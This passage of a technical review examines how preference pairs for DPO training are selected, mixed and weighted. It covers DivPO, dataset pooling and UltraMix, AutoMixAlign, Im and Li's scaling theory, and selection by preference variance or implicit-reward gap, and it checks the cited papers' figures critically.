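Variety in the candidate answers does not by itself make the trained model's answers varied. Developers often pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, which makes the model favour a few safe answers over others that are nearly as good. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, change only how the pairs are selected and keep the DPO loss. Their method, DivPO, works as follows for each prompt:

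1. The model writes a set of answers, and a reward model or a fixed rule scores them.
2. Answers within a fraction ρ of the score range from the top form the chosen set. Those within the same distance of the bottom form the rejected set.
3. The most unusual answer in the chosen set becomes the chosen answer.
4. The most typical answer in the rejected set becomes the rejected answer.

"Unusual" can mean that the model gives an answer a low probability or that its words are rare among the other answers. A language model can also make the selection. Suppose the yeast advice scores 0.90 and is common, a flatbread recipe scores 0.84 and is rare, the advice to bake anyway scores 0.18 and is common, and an invented product recall scores 0.10 and is rare. With ρ at 20%, the cut-offs are 0.74 and 0.26. Ordinary best-over-worst selection chooses the yeast advice and rejects the recall story. DivPO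 chooses the flatbread recipe and rejects the advice to bake anyway, so its chosen answer is less common but scores 0.06 lower.

Lanchantin and colleagues tested this by asking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for random characters with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The original model used the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. They measured variety over 10,000 outputs, as the number of different values divided by the number of correctly formatted outputs. Variety with online DivPO was up to 30% higher than with the original model and up to 46% higher than with online DPO, and a separate reward model scored its outputs higher than online DPO's. For stories, they report a 74.6% increase in variety at win rates similar to those of standard methods.

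The character task is unusually easy because every correctly formatted output is equally good. For the main pairs, the team preferred a rare valid character to a common valid one, and it added ordinary valid-over-invalid pairs to protect quality. In open-ended writing, the reward model has to separate good unusual answers from strange ones, so a scoring mistake could make a strange answer the preferred one in training.

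In the character task, online DivPO produced up to 9% more variety than offline DivPO, whereas ordinary DPO lost more variety online than offline. The difference makes sense because DivPO favours rare answers, and a fixed set of pairs keeps pushing the model towards an answer that was rare at the start, even after it has become common. Online DivPO measures rarity again on new answers, so an answer that has become common can stop being preferred.

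## Mixing tasks, datasets and kinds of labeller

Most developers want one model that can chat, write code, solve mathematics problems and refuse dangerous requests, and few preference datasets cover all of these. The usual solution is to pool several datasets and run DPO on the result. With *k* datasets, D₁ to D_k, the training loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \sum_{z \in D_i} L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta, z)$$

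where *z* is a preference pair and α_i is a weight the developer sets. If every α_i is 1, each pair has the same influence and the largest dataset dominates. For example, HelpSteer has 10,681 pairs and the Tulu 3 preference mix has 272,898, so HelpSteer would supply less than 4% of the loss. Setting α_i to one over the size of the dataset gives both the same total weight, but each HelpSteer pair then counts about 26 times as much as a Tulu pair. Neither rule considers how hard a task is, or whether training on it helps or harms the others.

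### Five datasets under the same settings

Djuhera and colleagues trained eight models on each of their five public datasets, keeping each model's settings the same across datasets, and tested them on 14 benchmarks. The two main models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, both already fine-tuned on Tulu 3's SFT data. They trained each of these for one pass over the preference pairs in batches of 128, so larger datasets also meant more updates.

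| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Updates | Llama average | Qwen average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| Tulu 3 mix | 272,898 | 2,132 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| ORPO dataset | 44,218 | 345 | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| UltraFeedback | about 60,000 | about 470 | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| HelpSteer | 10,681 | 83 | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | about 55,000 | about 430 | 50.16 | 58.11 |

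The Tulu mix had the highest average of the five datasets on all eight models. The ORPO dataset and UltraFeedback came next, but their order is clear only for Llama and Qwen, where the ORPO dataset did better. For the other six models, the two datasets' averages are swapped between the paper's summary and its detailed results.

Code-Preference-Pairs is an all-programming dataset in which each rejected answer is the chosen program with bugs inserted. Training on these pairs raised Llama's HumanEval score from 57.93 to 70.68, the best result from any of the five datasets. It also lowered Llama's score on ARC-C, a test of school science questions, from 54.95 to 45.05. Scores on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, two tests of common sense, fell by 7.0 and 6.5 points. Llama's overall average barely changed, but without the two code tests it fell from 50.0 to 48.4.

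Qwen lost almost nothing, and its HumanEval score rose from 72.66 to 84.54. Its ARC-C score rose slightly, and its average on the twelve other tests stayed at 55.3. The harm from narrow data therefore depends a good deal on the model. Some side effects were positive. For example, Llama's TruthfulQA score rose from 46.84 to 56.15 after training on code, nearly as much as after training on the Tulu mix.

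The experiment can't show that the Tulu mix did best because it covers many tasks, since size and variety changed together. Training on HelpSteer took only 83 updates, which would probably have had little effect whatever the dataset contained. The settings for Llama and Qwen also came from the developers of Tulu 3, and may have favoured their own data. The ORPO dataset beat the larger UltraFeedback on both main models, so size doesn't fully explain the results. A cleaner test would draw the same number of pairs from each dataset.

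The ORPO dataset has a larger share of mathematics than the Tulu mix but fewer mathematics pairs, about 12,800 against 45,600. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that the number of pairs may matter more than the share, because the Tulu mix did better on mathematics. On both main models, however, the Tulu mix did better only on MATH, and the ORPO dataset did better on GSM8K. Even training on Code-Preference-Pairs, which has no mathematics prompts, raised Llama's MATH score from 12.08 to 15.11.

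### Building UltraMix

Djuhera and colleagues then tried to build a better mixture from the same five sources. They sorted the prompts by task and had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rate each prompt's difficulty and quality (how clear, specific and well structured it was). The reward model FsfairX scored both answers to each prompt. In four of the datasets, it scored the chosen answer higher in only 70–80% of pairs. The share was higher in Code-Preference-Pairs, where a bug is easier to recognise than a slightly less helpful reply.

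They built the mixture, UltraMix, in five steps:

1. Keep a pair only if its prompt is rated "good" or "excellent", is harder than "very easy", and has a chosen answer that FsfairX scores above the rejected one.
2. Within each dataset, drop the quarter of pairs whose chosen answers have the lowest scores. For Code-Preference-Pairs, drop the lowest 80% so that code does not crowd out other tasks.
3. Remove duplicate prompts, since the Tulu mix contains much of UltraFeedback. This leaves 170,000 pairs.
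4. Add 17,000 pairs, described as mathematics and code, in which the chosen answer again has the higher score.
5. Add 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with high-scoring chosen answers, accepting prompts of only "average" quality.

| Training pairs | Llama average | Qwen average | Llama IFEval | Llama HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 mix | 53.96 | 59.56 | 80.35 | 67.24 |
| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 54.16 | 60.48 | 79.38 | 65.61 |
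| UltraMix, 187,000 pairs | 55.36 | 61.62 | 80.19 | 68.06 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.04 | 62.05 | 81.13 | 69.05 |

The first UltraMix, with 170,000 pairs, improved the average scores but scored lower on IFEval and code. Djuhera and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the filters, which removed many information-seeking and reasoning prompts that the team considers important for following instructions. In their detailed breakdown, the Tulu mix has about 104,500 information-seeking pairs and the first UltraMix has about 53,400. Reasoning pairs fell from about 24,800 to 9,500, while code pairs rose slightly.

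The filters probably had this effect because they applied the same thresholds to every task. A user who asks why her dough has not risen may leave out the recipe and the kitchen temperature, so a judge could rate the prompt as average. By contrast, a mathematics problem usually has to state everything needed to solve it. FsfairX also tended to score answers higher when the prompt was difficult and well written, so the cut in step 2 would remove more pairs from everyday questions, even when the preferred answer was clearly better.

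But information-seeking prompts probably don't explain higher IFEval scores. They make up about half of both UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, yet on Llama, UltraFeedback slightly lowered the IFEval score and HelpSteer raised it by only 1.5 points. The Tulu mix, which has a smaller share of such prompts, raised it by 7.9. A question can seek information without setting any of the constraints that IFEval checks. The drop after filtering was also small, since IFEval has 541 prompts and one point is about five of them.

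### Whether the recipe explains the gains

The task mix that the paper gives when explaining the recipe conflicts with its detailed breakdown by category.

| Training pairs | Information seeking, with recipe | Information seeking, detailed | Mathematics, with recipe | Mathematics, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 mix | 48.6% | 38.3% | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 28.5% | 31.4% | 24.8% | 18.6% |
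| UltraMix, 187,000 pairs | 33.4% | 31.8% | 22.1% | 19.3% |
| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 38.7% | 32.7% | 19.6% | 19.0% |

The figures given with the recipe can't be right if step 5 added only 3,000 pairs, because they imply that information-seeking pairs rose from about 62,000 to 74,000. The detailed figures imply an increase of about 2,700, which fits. They also put the original loss of information-seeking prompts at 7 percentage points instead of 20.

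However, the detailed figures don't fit the description of step 4. By those figures, mathematics and code together gained only about 7,000 pairs, while information seeking and reasoning gained about 10,000. The paper's appendix instead describes this step as adding back high-scoring pairs from all five datasets. The rise from 54.16 to 55.36 is therefore not good evidence that extra mathematics and code help.

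The reported shares of each source suggest that step 5 added almost 12,000 Tulu pairs to UltraMix but also removed nearly 9,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Removing duplicates may have caused this exchange, because the procedure keeps whichever version of a prompt has the higher-scoring chosen answer. If so, the last gain of 0.68 points on Llama came from changing many more pairs than the net increase of about 3,000.

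Djuhera and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They filtered the Tulu mix alone, removing every pair in which FsfairX ranked the rejected response above the chosen one. This raised the averages to 54.94 on Llama and 60.48 on Qwen. The gain is nearly half of UltraMix's advantage over the Tulu mix on Llama and more than a third on Qwen. The filtered mix also equals or beats the 170,000-pair mixture, without any new data.

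They also tested the UltraMix recipe with only this filter, leaving out the rules on prompt quality and task balance. The averages were 51.74 and 57.77, well below those of the unfiltered Tulu mix. If this version drew on all five sources, as the full recipe does, then adding the other four datasets lowered the averages by about three points compared with filtering the Tulu mix alone. On Llama, the MATH score fell from 22.79 to 13.82. Pooling datasets can considerably harm performance even when a reward model ranks the preferred response higher in every pair. The finished UltraMix avoids most of this risk because 81% of its pairs come from the Tulu mix.

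Djuhera and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. The best substitute is consistency across models. On all eight, the 190,000-pair version beat the 187,000-pair version, and both beat the Tulu mix. But the team revised the recipe after seeing benchmark scores for Llama and Qwen, which gained 2.1 and 2.5 points over the Tulu mix with the final recipe. The other six models gained 1.1 to 1.9 points. These smaller gains are a fairer estimate of what a developer could expect on a new model, though they were measured on the same benchmarks that guided the recipe.

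### An earlier experiment on pooling

Bernardelle and Demartini (2024), in *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences*, found a much larger benefit from combining datasets. They used DPO to train OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B on three datasets, separately and combined. The datasets were 7,560 conversational pairs from Capybara, 12,900 question-answering pairs from OpenOrca, and a version of UltraFeedback with 63,600 pairs. They set aside a fifth of each for evaluation and testing, then trained on 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the rest, with three random seeds each time.

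The measure was the share of MT-Bench comparisons the trained model won against its starting point, minus the share it lost. The best results were 19.1 points for the pooled data and 7.5 to 8.5 points for the separate datasets.

The full pool was also the largest training set, but size can't explain the whole difference. The pool averaged 15.4 points over its five sizes, and none exceeded 19.1. UltraFeedback's best result was 8.3. If two pool sizes had scored 8.3 or less, the pool's average would have been at most 14.8, so at least four of the five must have scored above 8.3. Three of the five contained fewer pairs than the full UltraFeedback training set, so at least two of those smaller sets beat UltraFeedback's best result.

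MT-Bench is a small test, and the results varied noticeably between seeds, with a marked dip at 60% of the data. The test may also have favoured some datasets. Capybara produced nearly as large a gain as UltraFeedback from about an eighth as many pairs, which Bernardelle and Demartini attribute to Capybara's conversational prompts. MT-Bench consists of two-turn conversations, so a test of single questions might not have shown the same advantage.

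These results are consistent with the losses in the UltraMix experiments. Bernardelle and Demartini combined general conversation and question-answering data, and tested on similar tasks. The five UltraMix sources, by contrast, include a large code-only dataset, and the benchmarks range from common sense to competition mathematics.

### Human and AI labels in one pool

Pooling datasets usually mixes labellers too. A pool of HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, for example, combines human ratings with GPT-4's. DPO has no term for the source of a label, so it fits the average preference, weighted by how many pairs each labeller labelled.

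Suppose people prefer a short answer to a long one 60% of the time, while an AI labeller prefers the long one 80% of the time. In a pool with 10,681 human labels and 60,000 AI labels on similar prompts, labellers prefer the long answer in about 74% of comparisons. A model trained on this pool learns to favour long answers, even though people more often prefer short ones. If people label only the chat prompts and the AI labels only the code, a difference between the labellers' preferences will look like a difference between the tasks.

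Comparing whole datasets gives only weak evidence about which labeller is better, because the datasets also differ in size and prompt quality. Djuhera and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hamish Ivison and colleagues, in which synthetic datasets outperformed human-labelled ones. In Djuhera and colleagues' own experiments, UltraFeedback, labelled by GPT-4, beat the human-labelled HelpSteer on both main models. But UltraFeedback has about six times as many pairs, and HelpSteer's prompts are weaker, with 35% rated average or worse. The reward model FsfairX matched the labels in both datasets at a similar rate, although it was trained partly on UltraFeedback and so would be expected to match GPT-4's labels more often.

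UltraMix is not a good test of mixed labels either. Its main filter removes pairs that FsfairX ranks the other way, so the remaining labels largely reflect one reward model's rankings, whoever gave them originally. Only 1.7% of the pairs come from HelpSteer. To isolate the effect of mixing human and AI labels, an experimenter would need to have humans and an AI label the same pairs, then vary the share of labels taken from each.

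### Setting the weights during training

Instead of fixing the mixture in advance, a developer can adjust it as the model learns. Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, begin by training a separate specialist model on each dataset with DPO. They record the specialist's loss on every pair, then train one general model to come close to all the specialists at once:

$$\min_\theta \max_i \frac{1}{|D_i|} \sum_{z \in D_i} \max\{L(\theta,z) - L(\theta_i,z),\, 0\}$$

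Here θ_i stands for the specialist's parameters. The difference between the two losses, called the excess loss, measures how much the general model still has to learn from a pair. Setting negative values to zero stops training from improving further on pairs where the general model already matches the specialist.

Suppose the general model has a loss of 0.60 on each code pair and 0.50 on each chat pair, while the code specialist has a loss of 0.58 and the chat specialist 0.40. The excess loss is 0.02 for code and 0.10 for chat, so the method shifts weight to chat even though code has the higher total loss. Starting from equal weights, an update that multiplies each weight by the exponential of its excess loss gives chat 52% and code 48%.

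The reweighting version samples every dataset equally and changes how much each contributes to the loss. The resampling version draws more pairs from datasets with larger excess loss. Corrado and colleagues tested both on Zephyr-7B-SFT, using chat data from Chatbot Arena or UltraFeedback, code data from CodeUltraFeedback and safety data from PKU-SafeRLHF. Each column below averages a different set of benchmarks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

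| Method | Chat and code | Chat and safety | Chat, code and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 36.08 | 31.85 | 39.18 |
| Pool with every pair equal | 35.14 | 49.37 | 50.95 |
| Equal sampling from each dataset | 35.47 | 53.21 | 44.96 |
| Average of the specialists' parameters | 39.43 | 50.51 | 51.50 |
| Adaptive reweighting | 41.75 | 53.50 | 54.38 |
| Adaptive resampling | 40.19 | 53.81 | 53.18 |

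Simple pooling of chat and code data left the model worse than it started. Neither fixed rule was reliably better than the other. Equal sampling scored 3.8 points higher with chat and safety data, but 6.0 points lower with all three kinds. The adaptive methods had the two highest averages in every column, though with chat and safety data they led equal sampling by at most 0.6 points.

Some of the differences are hard to explain by task mix alone. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the starting model scored 49.90, the chat specialist 44.60 and the code specialist 52.16. The model trained on pooled chat and code data scored only 37.77, below both specialists. Adding safety data to the pool raised the score to 50.00, while sampling equally from the three datasets gave 27.70. The tables show no margins of error, so swings this large are a reason for caution about the smaller leads.

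Resampling has a practical advantage when there are many small datasets. Corrado and colleagues combined 10,000 safety pairs with ten copies of a 250-pair code set, treating each copy as a separate task. With equal sampling over the eleven tasks, reweighting would use only about 1,136 safety pairs in one pass, and the model's score for avoiding toxic answers never rose above 90%. Resampling drew more safety pairs, and the score soon came close to 100%.

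Training the specialists and the general model takes about as many updates as two ordinary DPO runs, which is fewer than trying a long list of mixtures would take. But the method uses each specialist's training loss as a target, and a DPO model's loss can fall while its answers get worse. The loss of a specialist that has memorised its pairs would be a poor target.

*FastMix* (2026) uses gradient descent to learn mixture weights for supervised fine-tuning. It took 2.2 GPU hours to choose a mixture for a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, compared with 115.9 and 117.4 hours for two earlier methods. The resulting model led the next best by 5.5 points. The search used only mathematics scores, but the mixture also gave the best results on tests of code and graduate-level science. The experiments used imitation data, so it is unclear whether the same search would work for DPO, where the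 value of a pair depends on the difference between its two answers.

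## How many pairs are needed, and which ones

Mixture weights determine how much each task counts in training, but not how many pairs a developer should collect for it. Theory gives only the rough guidance that more varied data needs more pairs in total and more training steps. Experiments on selecting pairs are more practical, and they show that training on a tenth of a dataset often works about as well on chat benchmarks as training on all of it, sometimes even when the tenth is a random sample.

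### A model of varied data

*Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (Im and Li, 2024) analyses how DPO learns many values at once. Its running example comes from Anthropic's persona dataset, which contains statements that either fit a given personality or contradict it. Each prompt asks the model whether it would say a statement. For the risk-averse persona, the chosen answer is "yes" for a statement about preferring safe investments and "no" for one about enjoying large gambles.

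The theory represents each value by two clusters of prompts, one that fits the value and one that contradicts it. With *K* values and *Q* pairs from each cluster, the dataset has N = 2KQ pairs. A prompt enters the calculation as an embedding, the list of numbers in the model's last hidden layer:

$$g(x) = b \pm c_i + \text{noise}$$

The vector *b* is common to all prompts, and *c_i* is a vector of length 1 that stands for value *i*. The sign depends on the cluster. These vectors are all perpendicular, so learning about risk does not affect learning about honesty. To keep the calculation manageable, Im and Li also assume that each answer is a single token and that training changes only the last layer.

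The reward margin of pair *j* then grows at the rate

$$\frac{dr_j}{dt} = \frac{\beta^2}{\tau N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(-r_i)\, a_{ij}\, g(x_i)^\top g(x_j)$$

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The factor a_ij is 2 if pairs *i* and *j* have the same chosen and rejected answers, −2 if the two answers have swapped places, and 0 if the pairs have no answer in common. One pair therefore helps another to the extent that their prompts have similar embeddings and their labels favour the same answer.

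For a pair about risk, each of the *Q* pairs in its own cluster contributes about 2(1 + |b|²) to the sum. If the opposite cluster uses the same two answers with the labels swapped, each of its pairs contributes −2(−1 + |b|²), which is positive when *b* is short. Together the two clusters contribute 4Q, and pairs about other values add little. At the start of training σ(−r) is ½, so the margin grows at a rate of β²/(Kτ), which depends on the number of values but not on the number of pairs per cluster.

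A full proof has to allow for noise and for answers that several values share. Im and Li show that, under their conditions, every training margin stays within these limits:

$$\frac{\beta^2}{8K\tau}\,t \;\le\; r_j(t) \;\le\; \frac{5\beta^2}{K\tau}\,t \qquad \text{for} \quad t \le \frac{K\tau \log 3}{5\beta^2}$$

With *K* values, the guaranteed growth falls as 1/*K*, but the period the guarantee covers lengthens in proportion to *K*. At the end of that period, every margin lies between 0.027 and 1.10, whatever *K* is. Sixteen values therefore take sixteen times as many steps as one to reach the same guaranteed margin.

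Much of this slowdown disappears if training is measured in passes over the data. With the same number of pairs per value, sixteen values make a dataset sixteen times as large, so one pass takes sixteen times as many updates. If small-batch updates behave like the full-gradient steps of the theory, the model learns about as much about each value in one pass as it would from a pass over that value's pairs alone. When values have unequal numbers of pairs, the same formula implies that the model learns each value at a speed proportional to its share of the data. It learns a value with 4% of the pairs at about 4% of the speed it would if trained on that value alone, which is one reason to reweight small datasets.

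### The scaling law

Im and Li also bound the error on new pairs, defined as the chance that a new pair from the same distribution has a margin of zero or less:

$$\text{error} \;\le\; 2KQ^2 e^{-Q/45}$$

The table shows how many pairs bring this bound below 5%.

| Values (*K*) | Pairs per cluster (*Q*) | Pairs in total (2*KQ*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 764 | 1,528 |
| 10 | 880 | 17,600 |
| 100 | 995 | 199,000 |
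| 1,000 | 1,108 | 2,216,000 |

With ten times as many values, each cluster needs only about 115 more pairs. The scaling law in the paper's title is that the number of pairs needed per value grows with the logarithm of the number of values. The total number of pairs therefore grows slightly faster than the number of values, so greater variety requires more data mainly because each new value needs its own pairs.

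The figures in the table should not guide anyone's data collection. The theorem allows the error bound to fail with a probability of up to

$$8KQ^{9/4}e^{-m}$$

where *m* is the smaller of two numbers: Q^(3/4)/256, and √Q times an unspecified constant. For a single value, this limit is above 1 until *Q* reaches about 143,000, whatever the constant is. At 880 pairs per cluster, the theorem therefore guarantees nothing. The logarithmic law also comes from the error bound alone. Because *m* eventually grows only as √Q, keeping the probability of failure low as *K* grows without limit requires *Q* to grow with the square of the logarithm.

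Im and Li write that the number of pairs per value must grow logarithmically, but an upper bound on error can only show how many pairs are enough. Their assumptions suggest that far fewer would be enough. The theorem requires a typical prompt to lie within 0.07 of its cluster's centre, while the centres of opposite clusters are 2 apart. When prompts scatter this little and values share few answers, the growth formula gives nearly every new prompt a positive margin after training on one pair per cluster.

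The growth formula is more useful than the bound. It shows which pairs improve learning on one another and why each value is learned less well when more values share a fixed training budget. It also extends to other offline methods, because changing the loss only replaces the factor σ(−r) with another function of the margin. Longer answers add terms to the formula, and Im and Li have no guarantee for these.

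The theory defines variety narrowly, however. Every prompt has one correct label, and no two values disagree about it. The *K* values could just as well be *K* unrelated tasks, so the theory doesn't cover people who want different answers to the same question.

### The test with sixteen personas

To test the predicted slowdown, Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 randomly chosen personas. They trained only the last layer in one set of runs and the whole network in another. After the same number of steps, models trained on more personas had smaller reward margins on both training statements and new ones. For fully trained Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, a straight line relating the number of personas to test error explained 95% to 99% of the variation.

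These results support the prediction about speed and show that the effect isn't limited to the last layer. They don't show that a model trained on sixteen personas ends up worse. After a fixed number of steps, each of the sixteen has had about a sixteenth of the training that a single persona would have had, so the model might have a lower limit or might be approaching the same limit more slowly. Continuing each run until its margins stopped growing would distinguish the two.

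The personas also fit the theory's assumptions only partly. Their embeddings were similar at first and became nearly perpendicular after Im and Li subtracted the component the embeddings shared, but the subtraction itself accounts for some of that change. The theorem also allows any one token to recur at most four times among the clusters' answers, and sixteen personas that all use "yes" and "no" would exceed that limit.

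### Choosing prompts by preference variance

If each task needs a certain number of useful pairs, a developer can save labels by choosing those pairs well. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, rank prompts by how strongly a reward model distinguishes between a model's own answers to them. They calculate the score before anyone labels the prompt:

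1. The model that is about to be trained writes *n* answers, five in their experiments.
2. A separate reward model scores each answer.
3. For every two answers *i* and *j*, the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference in score into a probability p_ij that *i* is better.
4. The preference variance, or PVar, is the average squared distance of these probabilities from one half:

$$\mathrm{PVar}(x) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j}\left(p_{ij} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

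PVar lies between 0 and 0.25. Four answers about the bread dough with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a PVar of 0.155. If the scores were 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5, PVar would be 0.006, although GRPO would compute essentially the same advantages in both cases.

PVar also differs from the gap between the best and worst scores. If four of five answers score 0 and the fifth scores 10, the gap is 10, but PVar is only 0.10 because six of the ten comparisons are ties. Scores of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 have a smaller gap but a higher PVar, 0.20.

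A short calculation shows why low variance can mean a weak training signal. Suppose a labeller prefers answer *a* to answer *b* with probability q_ab, while the policy's implicit rewards give a probability of p_ab. Averaged over the possible labels, the DPO gradient for this pair is

$$-\beta\,(q_{ab} - p_{ab})\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(b \mid x)\big)$$

When training starts, the policy is the same as the reference model and p_ab is ½. The size of the gradient averaged over pairs is then at most

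$$\beta\,\sqrt{\mathrm{PVar}(x)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(b \mid x)\big\|^2}$$

by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, if PVar is computed from the labeller's probabilities. Labellers who are nearly indifferent pick *a* about as often as *b*, so their labels push in opposite directions and mostly cancel out.

Guo and colleagues prove a different bound, proportional to the cube root of PVar, in which the variance comes from the policy's own implicit rewards. This bound can't hold for ordinary labelled pairs at the start of training, when all implicit rewards are zero. The variance is then zero, so the bound would make the gradient zero too, but DPO starts with a weight of β/2 on every pair. A second theorem uses the reward model's variance and avoids this contradiction by adding error terms. One of them is twice the largest disagreement between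 the reward model and the implicit reward on any answer. If that disagreement is 1, the term is 2, which is eight times the highest possible PVar, so the bound can't be used to separate useful prompts from useless ones.

The calculation with labellers' probabilities doesn't fully explain the experiments either. In most of them, Guo and colleagues paired the answer with the highest reward-model score with the lowest-scoring one. A fixed label doesn't average out, so the first update gives a pair the same weight whether its scores differ by 5 or by 0.05. Low-variance prompts may be less useful because the label is a weak indicator of quality, or because the answers are nearly identical in wording.

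### How much preference variance helps

Guo and colleagues trained two models on the half of each dataset with the highest PVar, the half with the lowest, and a random half. The scores below are length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates, followed by Arena-Hard win rates.

| Model and prompts | Highest half | Random half | Lowest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 36.2 / 32.2 | 34.9 / 31.0 | 34.8 / 30.7 |
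| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 / 30.0 | 33.6 / 28.8 | 32.9 / 29.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 31.2 / 19.6 | 31.0 / 17.7 | 30.1 / 18.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 / 20.4 | 29.1 / 18.0 | 28.2 / 16.7 |

The highest-variance half beat the random half in all eight comparisons, by 1.8 points on average. But the lowest-variance half also improved the model. The original Llama model scored 24.8 on AlpacaEval, and training on the low-variance UltraFeedback prompts raised that by 10.0 points, compared with 11.4 for the high-variance ones. On Arena-Hard, the lowest-variance half beat the random half in two of the four rows.

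Training loss also fell faster and further on the highest half. This is weaker evidence than the win rates, since a model can separate very different answers easily without learning much from them.

Guo and colleagues trained Llama on only the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest PVar, using the dataset's original pairs. This model won 37.0% of AlpacaEval comparisons before length correction, while training on the full dataset peaked at 36.5%, after about 64% of the data. With length correction, the model trained on the subset scored 34.3, compared with 32.5 for training on the full dataset. On Arena-Hard, the scores were 30.3 and 29.1.

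A lead of half a point is about four of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, well within the benchmark's sampling error. The length-controlled lead of 1.8 points is more convincing, but the comparison doesn't include a model trained on a random 10% of the pairs. Without one, it is impossible to tell how much of the result comes from PVar and how much from the full dataset containing more pairs than the model needed.

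The saving also applies only to labels. Guo and colleagues describe the pairs as human-annotated, although GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's ratings. To rank 60,000 prompts, a developer must generate and score 300,000 answers, and those scores are enough to make pairs without further labels. The method makes most sense when human judgements are expensive and clearly better than the reward model's.

### Choosing pairs with small implicit-reward gaps

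Qi and colleagues select individual pairs after labelling. They sort the pairs by implicit-reward gap, the reward margin under a DPO-trained model, and keep the 10% with the smallest gaps. The model used for ranking can differ from the one later trained on the selected pairs.

The justification again comes from the DPO gradient. Among pairs with positive margins, it gives the most weight to those with margins closest to zero, and Qi and colleagues infer that a model has the most to learn from these pairs. But these margins are calculated using the model that ranks the pairs. The model about to be trained starts with a margin of zero on every pair, so its first update gives easy and difficult pairs the same weight.

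The sorting also uses signed gaps, so it puts first the pairs with negative gaps, where the ranking model scores the rejected answer higher. If at least a tenth of the pairs have negative gaps, every selected pair will have one. That is plausible for some public datasets, since the reward model FsfairX scored the rejected answer higher in 20–30% of pairs in four of the five that Djuhera and colleagues examined. The rule may therefore select pairs that a good model gets wrong, or pairs with wrong labels, more often than close calls.

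Qi and colleagues trained Tulu-3-8B-SFT with DPO on four datasets. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates with GPT-4o as judge.

| Dataset | Pairs | Lowest-gap 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 385,000 | 17.92 | 16.58 | 17.84 |
| Skywork | 77,000 | 20.56 | 19.60 | 18.13 |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 18.41 | 17.53 | 18.44 |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 19.85 | 18.57 | 18.74 |

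The lowest-gap tenth beat the random tenth by 0.9 to 1.3 points on every dataset, and the order was the same for raw win rates. Each lead on its own is within sampling error, but chance is less likely to explain leads on every dataset.

The result for a random tenth of the pairs is more informative for someone deciding how many pairs to buy. Models trained on it scored on average only 0.2 points below those trained on the full dataset, and on Skywork they scored 1.5 points above. Most of the apparent benefit of using less data therefore didn't depend on selecting the pairs. Some of the runs on the full dataset may have trained for too long, since ten times as many pairs meant many more updates.

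All these scores are low for this model. It scores 2.57 here before DPO, whereas Pan and colleagues and Geng and colleagues reported about 12 for it on the same benchmark. The scores in the table can still be compared with each other, but not with theirs.

### Small gaps or large gaps

A rule that favours small gaps seems to contradict most other advice about preference pairs. Geng and colleagues found that gains grew with the difference in quality until it reached about half a point on a five-point scale. The UltraMix recipe discards pairs in which a reward model prefers the rejected answer, which Qi and colleagues prioritise. PVar favours prompts whose answers have very different scores.

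These rules can agree because they measure different things. PVar describes a prompt before anyone has chosen a pair, while the implicit-reward gap describes one labelled pair. Suppose a reward model scores four answers about dough at 1, 2, 3 and 6, giving the prompt high PVar, and the pair contrasts the best answer with the worst. If a DPO-trained model assigns the two answers nearly equal implicit rewards, the gap is small and both methods would select the pair. If the DPO-trained model agrees with the reward model that one answer is much better, the gap is large and only the PVar method would select it.

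Guo and colleagues found that prompts with high PVar gave better results than prompts with the largest difference between any two reward-model scores. They tested both on HH-RLHF and WebGPT, a dataset of questions that require web research, and computed the rankings with reward models of one, three and eight billion parameters. PVar did better in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.1 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval. They say its advantage widened with the smallest reward model, but on HH-RLHF the raw lead narrowed from 2.0 points to 1.0, and on WebGPT it hardly changed.

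Which kind of gap works better may depend on how reliable the labels are. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers choose the worse of two answers 47% of the time if the answers' rewards differ by only 0.1, so a single label provides almost no information. A small gap under a DPO-trained model is more promising if people can see a clear difference that the model has missed. To settle the conflict, an experimenter would have to apply both rules to the same pairs and train the same model on each selection.

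### Whether selection narrows the range of tasks

Ranking all prompts together by a single score can change the mix of tasks. PVar is low when a model gets a mathematics problem right every time, but also when it makes much the same mistake every time. Guo and colleagues contrast a question about whether the model is an AI assistant, which produces similar answers, with a request for help in hacking a computer, which can produce anything from a refusal to instructions. Keeping only high-PVar prompts could therefore fill a dataset with safety questions and open-ended requests. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard would not reveal the loss of many simple factual or mathematical prompts.

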